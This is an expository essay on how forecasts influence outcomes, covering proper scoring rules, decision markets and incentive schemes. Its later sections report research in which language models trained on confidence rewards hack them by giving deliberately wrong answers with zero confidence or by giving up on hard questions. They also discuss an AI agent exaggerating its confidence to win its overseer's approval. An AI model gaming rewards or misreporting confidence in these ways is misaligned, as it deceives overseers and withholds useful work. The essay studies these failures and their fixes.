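The audit can't eliminate the exaggeration entirely because its squared penalty, like the Brier score, barely punishes very small errors. A penalty proportional to the error, rather than to its square, would eliminate it in this example. The forecaster gains less than 0.0008 Brier points from the first percentage point of exaggeration, so an expected penalty of 0.0008 per percentage point of error would be enough. But the auditor would have to reliably detect errors of a single percentage point. In practice, the exaggeration that remains under a large squared penalty may be too small to matter.

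Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audit. The forecaster then has no stake in the event and does best by reporting the original probability, which avoids the penalty. As Chan acknowledges, this assumes that an audit can measure how far a report is from that probability, and it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A principal who could measure the probability that well would also have less need for the forecast.

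Choosing another standard rule doesn't solve the problem either. In Chan's numerical results for the reversion model, the quadratic and spherical rules kept forecasts closer to honest than the log score did, but no rule was best throughout the drift model. A principal who doesn't know how the public will react therefore can't be sure which rule to use.

### Is the best-scoring report dishonest or irrational?

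A forecaster who reports 76.7% while expecting 71.3% knowingly makes a false statement. The forecaster is dishonest but not irrational, because their belief is accurate and misreporting it earns a higher score. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty because a reader can rely on a self-consistent forecast when making a decision. In the Covid-19 example, no single probability meets this standard, so an honest forecaster would have to explain how the officials' response affects the outcome instead of publishing one number.

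It is harder to say what is rational when the forecast is the forecaster's private belief and that belief affects the event. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined such cases in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In one, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − c/2, where c is the strength of Emily's belief, from 0 to 1, that the first child is there.

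If Emily fully believes what she sees, each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected Brier score, summed over all eleven beliefs, is −2.5. If she instead convinces herself that the first child isn't there, she loses a point for that belief, but the other ten children are certain to come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her total is −1. As with the exaggerated bank-run forecast, she accepts an error in return for greater certainty.

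Most people would say that Emily is irrational if she denies the existence of a child in plain view. This is a problem for the theory that the best beliefs are those with the highest expected accuracy. Greaves calls the offer an "epistemic bribe". Under the log score, complete disbelief would receive an infinite penalty, but Emily would still do best by assigning a probability of only about 6% to the first child being there. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Greaves's examples of knowingly false beliefs involve several propositions at once, while their own results show that the conflict can arise with only one.

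Greaves compares several theories of how a rational person should choose beliefs. An evidential theory judges each possible belief by how accurate it would be if the person held it. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecaster who followed this theory would choose the best-scoring report, while one of the causal theories Greaves discusses would lead to a self-consistent forecast. Under that causal theory, the person keeps adjusting a belief until no other belief looks more accurate given the probabilities they now accept. Greaves concludes that a causal theory handles most of the puzzles well, but that no theory of this kind gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

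Some philosophers accept that the effects of a belief matter to whether someone should hold it. The *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a view of this kind against the objection about bribes. It also mentions a related 2023 proposal by Barnett, that people may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if they asserted it. Applied to probabilities, this would let the newspaper publish 10%, 60% or 90% but not 100%, though it wouldn't determine which of the three to choose. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would be equally honest and accurate, but the second would probably cause a bank run.

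## When the forecast steers a decision

In the Covid-19 example, no single forecast could be accurate, because officials imposed distancing whenever the forecast was high. The forecaster could instead give them two numbers, a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both remain accurate whatever the officials decide. This is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen under each of several possible actions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, makes a separate temperature projection for each future emissions scenario.

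Someone choosing between actions needs conditional forecasts, because one overall probability doesn't show which action is better. Conditional forecasts also solve part of the problem of influence, but only part. If the forecast affects cases only by changing what the officials do, then the chance of many cases given distancing doesn't depend on the forecast, though the forecaster can still affect which action the officials take.

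### When an accurate conditional forecast exists

Boeken and colleagues work out when a diagram of which factors can affect which others guarantees that an accurate conditional forecast exists. The guarantee holds if the report can affect the outcome only through the action. If the report can affect the outcome in any other way, some of the ways the factors could affect one another allow no accurate forecast, although others may.

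A frightening forecast might keep people at home whatever officials decide. The chance of many cases without a distancing policy would then depend on the forecast again, and the scoring rule could again reward the forecaster for influencing the outcome. The forecaster could condition on the public's behaviour too, but would need a forecast for every combination of policy and behaviour.

A hidden common cause creates a similar problem. If officials see hospital data that the forecaster doesn't, and impose distancing when the data look bad, the outbreaks that get distancing will be worse than average. How much worse depends on how the officials combine the data with the forecast, so the forecast affects the case numbers to expect under distancing. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action may be hard to justify in practice.

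### Steering with a forecast that nobody checks

A forecaster who can give accurate conditional forecasts may not want to. In an example from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, by Othman and Sandholm (2010), a principal chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The principal asks the forecaster for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher reported probability, and scores the forecast for that action once the result is known.

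If the forecaster reports honestly, the principal takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first action and an honest 25% for the second, the principal takes the second. This halves the principal's chance of success but raises the forecaster's expected Brier score to about −0.19 and the expected log score from −0.693 to −0.562.

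Unlike a forecaster who exaggerates a published forecast, the forecaster here gains influence without giving up any accuracy, because the false number is about an action that the principal never takes. Over many such decisions, the principal would find that actions rated at 25% succeeded 25% of the time, and would see no sign of a problem. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a traffic forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict. By falsely forecasting a terrible jam there, the forecaster can send every driver to the more predictable Route B, and nobody will find out what traffic on Route A would have been like.

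Under a symmetric rule such as the Brier score, the forecaster prefers whichever action has a chance of success further from 50%. With two actions, the forecaster prefers the worse one whenever their chances of success add up to less than 100%. For example, a forecaster would steer a principal from an action with an 80% chance of success to one with a 10% chance, but not to one with a 30% chance. The danger is greatest when every option is unlikely to succeed. If a drug company is choosing among compounds that each have less than a 50% chance of working, the forecaster gets the best expected score by getting it to test the one most likely to fail.

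Prediction markets have a related problem. Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that a decision maker could open one market for each action, then cancel all trades in the markets for actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market probability of being profitable. The market probabilities are 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance.

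If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar market is void, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to gain 0.11 Brier points from the correction. Because a market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, the trader steers the company towards the action whose forecast is most wrong, even if another action's outcome is more predictable.

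### Why ordinary rules can't prevent it

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule can solve this problem for a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast. They required only that the forecaster strictly prefer both that the principal take the best action and to forecast that action accurately. They did not require a strict incentive to be honest about every action, which is impossible when the principal never tests most of them.

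When a symmetric rule scores only the forecast for the action taken, an accurate forecast gets the same expected score whether that action has a 25% or a 75% chance of success. The forecaster therefore has no reason to prefer that the principal take the better action.

An asymmetric rule can make the forecaster want the principal to take the better action. Under the one-sided q² rule, for example, an accurate forecaster expects a score of 0.25 from the 50% action and 0.0625 from the 25% action. But the principal has to build a preference between outcomes into the score, which is easy only when the outcomes are just success and failure. When there are many outcomes, the principal must decide how much better each one is than the others, and Hudson argues that symmetric rules are attractive mainly because they avoid this task.

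Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that covers both kinds of rule. They let the decision depend on the forecast in any way, rather than assuming that the principal takes the action with the best forecast. They find that an ordinary proper rule can then fail even when the report affects the outcome only through the action. The forecaster may do best by giving a false forecast for the action the principal takes, as well as for those not taken.

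*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a case in which an honest forecast leads to an action under which the event has a 50% chance, and scores −0.25. A false forecast of 40% leads to an action under which the event has a 25% chance, and scores −0.21. This could happen if a company's usual supplier delivers on time half the time, a cheaper one delivers on time a quarter of the time, and the company will switch only if the forecast gives the cheaper one at least a 40% chance of delivering on time. A forecaster who says 40% for the cheaper supplier loses 0.0225 points for inaccuracy but gains 0.0625 because that supplier's deliveries are more predictable than the usual supplier's. The company then gives up twenty-five percentage points of reliability for a lower price, while believing it is giving up only ten.

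The proof relies only on the fact that, under every strictly proper rule, a wrong forecast of one event can score better than a right forecast of another. A principal choosing a scoring rule must therefore consider how the forecast will affect the decision, although a rule won't necessarily fail for every principal.

### Taking every action some of the time

Having the principal choose at random, with some chance of every action, can help remove the incentive to steer, but it is not enough by itself. If the principal takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, steering still raises the forecaster's expected Brier score in Othman and Sandholm's example, from −0.244 to −0.203.

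Chen and colleagues show that the principal can remove the incentive by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. If the principal takes an action that had a 10% chance of being chosen, the forecaster receives ten times the usual score. The forecast for that action is scored only a tenth of the time, so on average it has the same weight as if the principal were certain to take the action. The forecaster can still change which action the principal is likely to take, but this no longer changes the expected score.

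| How the principal decides and scores | Honest report (50%, 25%) | False report (20%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the better forecast | −0.250 | −0.188 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, ordinary Brier score | −0.244 | −0.203 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, score divided by the action's probability | −0.438 | −0.528 |

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless those questions carry proportionately more marks.

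They also prove that a decision market can't make honesty strictly best for every forecast unless every action has a positive chance of being chosen. If two forecasters' beliefs differ only about an action that the principal will never take, any given report earns them the same expected score. The same reports are therefore best for both, but their honest reports differ. When a single forecaster's report determines the decision, honesty can sometimes be strictly best even if the decision rule gives an action no chance, but only for unusual reports.

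In the example, taking the worse action 10% of the time lowers the principal's overall chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. The principal can reduce this loss by making the worse action less likely, but the possible payments grow in inverse proportion to its probability. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a forecaster could lose up to 1,000 Brier points on it instead of one. That doesn't affect a forecaster who cares only about the average score, but few people would accept such a contract. Hudson notes that if the forecaster is a machine-learning system, very small probabilities require a lot of training data. The principal would have to make about a million decisions to see 100 results from an action taken once in 10,000 decisions.

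The principal must also be willing to take an action that looks terrible. A hospital that asks which of three treatments is best can't give a patient one that the forecaster expects to be fatal just to keep the forecaster honest. But if the forecaster thinks the hospital will draw again when the lottery picks such a treatment, the incentive to lie returns, because calling a good treatment fatal would ensure that nobody tests the claim. Chen and colleagues accept that a commitment to follow the lottery may not be credible.

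The principal doesn't have to announce the probabilities in advance, or even decide on them before seeing the forecasts. The forecaster only has to expect every action to have some chance, and the principal has to divide by the probabilities actually used. A person who doesn't choose by formal lottery may not know these probabilities. Boeken and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the principal could use estimates instead without changing the expected score.

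The method is more practical when a bad choice does little harm and the principal makes the same kind of decision many times. It gives the principal an honest forecast for every action, which paying for a recommendation can't do.

### Paying the forecaster in the principal's own results

The company choosing between solar and wind could instead offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask which to build. The expert then wants the company to choose well, so the company can always follow the advice. Chen and colleagues present this as an alternative to choosing at random. Apart from some borderline cases, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all the payment rules that give an expert no reason to recommend a worse action or misstate the recommended action's prospects. These rules all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project, where each share pays in proportion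 to the decision maker's utility.

If the principal sells the shares at a rising price, the principal can also tell from the number bought how well the expert expects the project to do. Suppose a share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the price rises steadily from zero to $1 when the expert has bought two shares. An expert who thinks the chance of success is 50% buys until the price reaches 50 cents, getting one share for 25 cents in total and an expected profit of 25 cents. With a 25% project, the expert would buy half a share and expect a profit of about 6 cents, so the expert recommends the 50% project. These payments match the q² rule, where a report of r corresponds to buying 2r shares for a total of r² dollars.

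With more than two outcomes, shares can reveal only the expected utility of the recommended action, for the same reason that a principal-aligned rule can't elicit a whole distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and receives a Brier score for forecasting its outcome. Suppose the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another is certain to lead to the worst of the ten. On Brier's original scale, an accurate forecast scores −0.9 on average for the best action and 0 for the other, so the expert recommends the action with the worst outcome. Any strict reward for forecasting further details, such as how risky the project is, can lead the expert to recommend a slightly worse action because forecasting its details earns a higher reward.

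The principal can sometimes avoid this by dividing the work between two experts. In another of their examples, one expert may know the best action. The principal always follows that expert's recommendation and pays them a share of the result. A second expert then forecasts the outcome, and the principal can safely reward them using the Brier score because the forecast can't change the decision. But this also means the principal can't use the forecast to make a better decision.

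Shares also reward knowledge imprecisely. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when several experts advise on a decision, a rule that strictly rewards honesty about a project's value generally pays even experts whose information turns out to be useless. An ordinary prediction market would not pay them.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

If the expert's payment equals the principal's utility, the expert has an incentive to give probabilities that lead to the right action, but not to make them accurate. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster paid one point for success expects half a point from honestly reporting a 50% chance of success under one action and 25% under the other. Reporting 90% and 10% has the same expected payment because it leads to the same action.

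Boeken and colleagues fix this by giving the forecaster the principal's utility plus a small reward for accuracy. They assume that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than a known amount, Δ. The reward is Δ times a strictly proper score, with both the utility and the score scaled from 0 to 1. It is therefore always smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. In the example, the utilities differ by 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. With the Brier score plus one as the accuracy score, the forecaster gets 0.65 on average for an honest report, 0.618 for saying 90% for the first action, and about 0.41 for steering the principal to the second action.

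This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because they require a rule to work however close the actions' expected utilities are. A rule that relies on a known gap can fail if the principal is wrong about the gap. Suppose one investment is certain to make $50,000, and another has a 51% chance of making $100,000 and otherwise makes nothing. If $100,000 counts as one point of utility, the expected utilities are 0.50 and 0.51. With Δ still at 0.2 and Brier's original score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the forecaster expects 0.70 from the certain investment and 0.66 from the other, so it recommends the worse one. The principal could prevent this by setting Δ just below 0.01, but the forecaster would then have very little reason to be accurate. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know the gap when deciding whether to do something drastic, such as a risky operation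 or a bold marketing campaign.

All these payments require a utility that the principal can write down and measure. A company that cares only about profit already has one. A city council choosing a road scheme would have to put numbers on delays, noise, deaths and cost, and a forecaster paid by that formula would have reason to exploit anything the council left out. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or the principal's ability to report honestly, and that the probabilities may be valuable in themselves. Hudson proposes competition between forecasters, which requires neither a stated utility nor random choice. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an estimate of the inaccuracy penalty alone.

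### When the forecaster wants a particular decision

Forecasters may also have reasons unrelated to their scores to care which action the principal takes. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) points out that mechanisms like those above don't identify experts with a private stake in the action. Boutilier studied such experts when the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. If the principal knows that an expert would lose $500 from one of the decisions, it can restore the incentive to be honest by paying the expert $500 when it makes that decision. If the principal is unsure of the stake, Boutilier can only put limits on how far the expert misreports and how much the decision suffers.

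A principal may be able to make good decisions even without honest reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an agent who wants approval for a plan and reports its chance of success. The main example is an AI system that reports its confidence to get permission to act. The agent receives a proper score for the report and also values approval. If the principal wants to approve exactly the plans whose chance of success exceeds some threshold, the agent has a reason to exaggerate.

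Suppose the principal wants to approve plans with more than a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 Brier points to the agent. If the principal approves every report of at least 60%, an agent whose plan has a 50% chance will say 60%, losing 0.01 points for inaccuracy to gain 0.04. If the principal instead requires a report of 80%, that agent would lose 0.09 points by exaggerating enough to get approval, so it reports honestly. An agent whose plan has a 70% chance would lose only 0.01, so it says 80% and gets approval. At 60%, the loss equals the gain. The principal therefore approves the right plans, even though every agent with a plan between 60% and 80% claims 80%.

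Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a threshold exists under every strictly proper rule, provided that approval isn't worth too much to the agent. In this example, the limit is 0.16 points. If approval is worth more than that, an agent with a 60% plan would claim 100% if the threshold required it, so no threshold could keep out all the plans that the principal wants to reject. The principal also needs to know how much the agent values approval. In the model, the agent receives a score even when the principal rejects the plan, but in practice a principal who rejects a plan often never learns whether it would have worked.

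## When a model forecasts whether its own answer is right

A language model that gives an answer and then states its confidence is forecasting an event that it largely controls. Even when it can't find the right answer, it can give one that is certain to be wrong if that would improve its score.

Developers want models to state their confidence because the usual training makes them overconfident. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores each response, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess the same as admitting ignorance. An obvious remedy is to score the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule.

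### A perfect score for a wrong answer

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. If the reward is the Brier score alone, giving that answer with 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average. Gibberish with 0% confidence scores 0, the maximum. Under the log score, the honest response averages −0.673 and the gibberish again scores 0. Under either rule, an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has a higher expected score than any answer that could be right or wrong.

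In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, with each of these rewards. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. The model's accuracy fell to 0.03% or less in every case. Before this training, it answered about 25% of the BigMath problems correctly, and training it only for correctness instead raised that to 67%.

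The ruined models had the best calibration by the usual measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. On BigMath, the error was half a percentage point with the plain Brier and log rewards, lower than with any other reward that Tan and colleagues tried. It was above zero only because their program treats a stated confidence of 0 as about 0.5%.

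The model didn't need to understand the scoring rule for this to happen. Wrong answers with very low stated confidence earn more than honest attempts, so if the model produces some, training makes them more common. But the instructions told the model how confidence affected its score and that its aim was to maximize the score, so reasoning about the rule may also have contributed.

These experiments are good evidence that a model learns to act on the incentive during training when it can easily influence the outcome. The model needed only one word to give a wrong answer, received its reward immediately, and wrote about 256,000 responses during each training run. A model that forecast elections would find it much harder to make a result more certain, and would get far less feedback on its attempts. The experiments didn't test whether training would teach a model to influence events outside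 its own answers.

One way to remove the incentive is to hold the answer fixed. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a version of the log score to train a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already generated. If training adjusts only how the model states its confidence, the model gains nothing from a worse answer. But it also doesn't learn to answer better, and many developers want to improve both the answers and the stated confidence in the same training run.

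### What a reward for being right changes

Damani and colleagues give the model the usual point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. This is the one-sided q² rule again, with a right answer in place of rain. If p is the chance that the model's best answer is right, a model that states its confidence honestly earns p² on average. This average rises with p from 0 to 1, so the model can't gain by making its answer worse.

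The size of the correctness reward matters. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward for an honest response is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A wrong answer with no confidence still earns 0, so on those questions it is the better response. If the model gets one point for a right answer plus the log score, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 65%.

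| Reward | Honest response, p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 90% | A sure mistake pays more when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 100% |
| Log score alone | −0.611 | −0.673 | −0.325 | 100% |
| 1 if right, plus Brier | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | never |
| 1 if right, plus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 1 if right, plus log | −0.311 | −0.073 | 0.575 | about 65% |

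Damani and colleagues prove that, under their reward, a model expects to earn the most for any given answer by stating the true chance that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers with honestly stated confidence, it expects to earn the most from the one most likely to be right. Both results hold for other bounded proper rules if the reward for correctness at least equals the most that a model could lose on the scoring rule by being right instead of wrong. As with the bonus for rain, one point is just enough under the Brier score, and no finite reward is enough under the log score. A large reward still makes the log score's problem very small. With ten points for a right answer, the model expects to earn more reward from an answer sure to be wrong only when p is below about 0.01%.

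Tan and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards in which the bonus for being right can vary with the stated confidence, c. Write f(c) for the reward for a right answer and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. Their first two conditions make the rule proper. They require that

c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0

at every c, and that f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows. The third condition is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero.

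Checking the third condition near zero is enough because the slope of the best attainable reward is f(c) − g(c), which is smallest at zero confidence and never decreases as confidence rises. If the slope isn't negative at zero, the best attainable reward never falls as p rises, which is what Shi and colleagues require of a principal-aligned rule when the principal wants the event to happen.

Quizzes that penalize wrong answers, as proposed by Kalai and colleagues, also show more intuitively why such rewards work. One such quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −3 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Other penalties give other thresholds. Suppose the model takes all these quizzes at once, answering those whose thresholds are below its stated confidence and leaving the rest blank. Adding up the results, with more weight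 on the quizzes with small penalties, gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. A model that is more likely to be right does at least as well on every quiz, so it never gains from a worse answer. Tan and colleagues prove that all the rewards meeting their conditions have this form, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

### Training for accuracy and calibration together

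Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. Answering a question normally requires two of the original passages. The researchers removed neither, one or both of these, so that some questions were much harder than others.

Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, so stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier score cut the calibration error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%. The improvement carried over only partly to six sets of questions unlike the HotpotQA training data, where the error fell from 0.46 but was still 0.21.

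The researchers also trained two separate models, one only for correctness and the other to predict whether the first one's answers were right. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 63.0% and the calibration error was 0.07, almost as low as with the combined method. The second model can't gain by making answers wrong because it doesn't write them. The drawback is having to train and run two large models.

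### Giving up on the harder questions

Damani and colleagues' results show that a reward with no incentive for wrong answers can work. Tan and colleagues also tested rewards that should encourage wrong answers on some questions but not others. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct answered correctly. The first three columns are for a modified HotpotQA in which the model has both, one, or neither of the two passages it needs.

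| Reward | Both passages | One passage | Neither | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 42.4 | 67.4 |
| 1 if right, plus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| 1 if right, plus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| 1 if right, plus log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 63.4 |
| 1 if right, plus 0.19 × log | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 43.3 | 66.6 |

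The HotpotQA results fit the theory well. Doubling the Brier score reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth when it had both passages, and by more than half when it had neither. The log score, which has the higher threshold, reduced them more at every level of difficulty. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues used fewer datasets for two other small models, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct, which behaved largely as the theory predicts.

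The last row shows that a log score can be safe in practice. Multiplying it by 0.19 leaves an incentive for wrong answers only when confidence is below about 0.5%, and the model couldn't state a confidence that low. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only for correctness.

The mathematics results are harder to explain. A model trained with the doubled Brier score got no DeepMath problems right, not even the easier ones, 53% of which a model trained only for correctness gets right. On BigMath, the doubled score did almost no harm, even on the hardest third of the problems, where accuracy was 31.9% with it and 32.3% without it. According to the theory, a model should give up on many of those problems.

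The model's starting accuracy may be part of the reason. It began by getting only 16% of DeepMath problems right, so at first a wrong answer with zero confidence was the better response to most of them. Once it stopped attempting the problems, it could no longer learn to solve the ones within its reach. It also began low on BigMath, at 25%, but with a different prompt the original model already got 56% right there, compared with 32% on DeepMath. It may therefore have improved quickly enough on BigMath to pass the threshold before wrong answers became its usual response. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when models exploit these rewards to future work.

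These rewards also count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, which isn't always how a user would see it. If the passages needed to answer a question are missing, admitting ignorance may be more useful than guessing with a 20% chance of being right. The rewards are dangerous because they set an unintended threshold for giving up, and because they give a made-up answer the same score as an honest "Unknown" when the model reports zero confidence in both.

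### When the right incentive is too weak

Models have also lost accuracy under rewards that should never favour a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the same reward as Damani and colleagues to train models to search a copy of Wikipedia before answering. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 22.3% correctly when trained with the confidence reward and 43.1% when trained without it. A newer model, Qwen3-4B, scored 28.5% with the reward and 45.7% without it. The larger Qwen2.5-7B did better on Natural Questions with the confidence reward, but worse on the two other sets of questions.

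Xuan and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the models exploiting the reward. The 3B model's confidence figures provide some support for this. After training with the confidence reward, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time, up from 60%. We would expect this if the model had given up on many of the questions it got wrong. But giving up should not have increased the reward, because an honest attempt earns p² on average, which is always more than 0.

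A likely explanation is that a sure mistake hardly reduced the reward. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns only 0.01 more on average than a sure mistake. Training estimates such differences from a handful of responses to each question, so noise can easily hide one this small. Xuan and colleagues make the related point that, when the model states zero confidence, a right answer earns exactly the same reward as a wrong one.

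Their remedy is to widen the margin between right and wrong answers. A right answer with confidence c earns

1 + a(1 − (1 − c)²),

and a wrong one earns −bc², where a and b are positive weights. Even the least confident right answer now earns a full point more than the most cautious wrong one. If both weights are 1, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.11 instead of 0.01. The weights need to be equal, because otherwise the rule isn't proper. If a is twice b, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by claiming 67%.

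With the wider margin, the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 45.5%, slightly above that of the model trained without the confidence reward. Cutting the Brier score's weight to a third, which also widens the margin, gave 44.5%. But the calibration error was about 0.30 under both changes, compared with 0.09 under the original reward and 0.53 with no confidence reward. This comparison favors the original reward, because wrong answers given with zero confidence count as perfectly calibrated. Even so, confidence that is off by 30 percentage points is little help in deciding whether to trust an answer.

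One of Tan and colleagues' results also suggests that a weak incentive can be a problem. They tested a reward that meets all three of their conditions but punishes overconfidence severely. It gives c, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the model has a small chance p of being right, an honest attempt receives an average reward of only about p²/2. On DeepMath, accuracy was 26.4% under this reward, compared with 42.4% when the model was trained for correctness alone. The other rewards that met the conditions lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points.

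Training can go wrong even when the difference in reward is large. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small neural network a maze in which reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to a nearby safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. The network could always have reached the goal, but two standard training methods soon produced a network that always retreated. Retreating was the better choice while the network was still bad at mazes. Once it nearly always retreated, it made too few attempts at the goal to learn from them. With one of these methods, the same thing happened in every test where the safe square earned 0.3 or more. When the safe square earned 0.1, the network stopped using it almost entirely.

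Arora and colleagues found the same failure in language models that could answer "I don't know" to mathematics problems. Their solution keeps the three-way ranking but changes what training maximizes. With w as the value of a retreat, between 0 and 1, training maximizes

(1 − w) × ln(chance of success) + w × ln(1 − chance of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training always pushes the model strongly back towards trying. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious model trained this way gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. It solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems.

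## Scoring methods that cancel the reward for certainty

When a score depends only on one report and one outcome, every strictly proper rule rewards accurate forecasters more for at least one certain outcome than for any uncertain event. A principal can avoid this by comparing the forecaster with others who forecast the same event, or by comparing the forecast with many outcomes. Both methods remove the best attainable score, G, from the reward and leave only the inaccuracy penalty, D.

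### Scoring each forecaster against a rival

Suppose two forecasters report r₁ and r₂ for an event with true probability q, and each receives their own Brier score minus the other's. The first forecaster's expected payment is

[G(q) − D(q, r₁)] − [G(q) − D(q, r₂)] = D(q, r₂) − D(q, r₁).

G cancels because both forecasters are predicting the same event. If both are accurate, each has an expected payment of zero, whether the event is a toss-up or nearly certain. With more than two forecasters, each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments always add up to zero.

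In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) trace this kind of rule to a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak, who wanted a scheme that paid for itself. Hudson uses this kind of rule to stop forecasters from steering decisions.

In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster who must give a single number gets the best expected Brier score, −0.13, by saying exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care. Asking for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't help if there is only one forecaster. By claiming that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%, the forecaster can get the hospital to withhold it, which gives an expected score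 of −0.09 instead of −0.16.

Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters, who both know the true probabilities, and scores them against each other. If they disagree about an option, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. It then chooses the option that looks better. If only one forecaster claims that 95% of patients die with extra care, the hospital believes the other's forecast of 20% and gives the care, and the liar loses 0.5625 points to the rival. If both claim 95%, the hospital withholds the care and both score zero, but either could gain 0.5625 points by switching to the honest forecast of 20%.

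The forecasters could also mislead the hospital by making the wrong option look better. If both say that only 10% of patients die without extra care, the hospital withholds it. Either forecaster can then gain 0.64 by correcting the figure to 90%, because the hospital still believes the other's 10% and withholds care, so the outcome shows who was right.

Hudson's general proof has the same structure. An honest forecaster's expected payment is never below zero, because their own penalty is zero and the others' penalties can't be negative. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report, everyone's expected payment is zero. Any false report that leads to the wrong action, or that misstates the chosen action's prospects, would let someone raise their expected payment above zero, so it can't be part of an equilibrium. The principal therefore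 always takes the best action and gets an accurate forecast for it. Othman and Sandholm proved that this is impossible with one forecaster and a symmetric rule.

### Choosing when the forecasters disagree

A principal may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast every time. With two forecasters, it can average the forecasts instead if it maximizes expected utility or has similarly consistent preferences.

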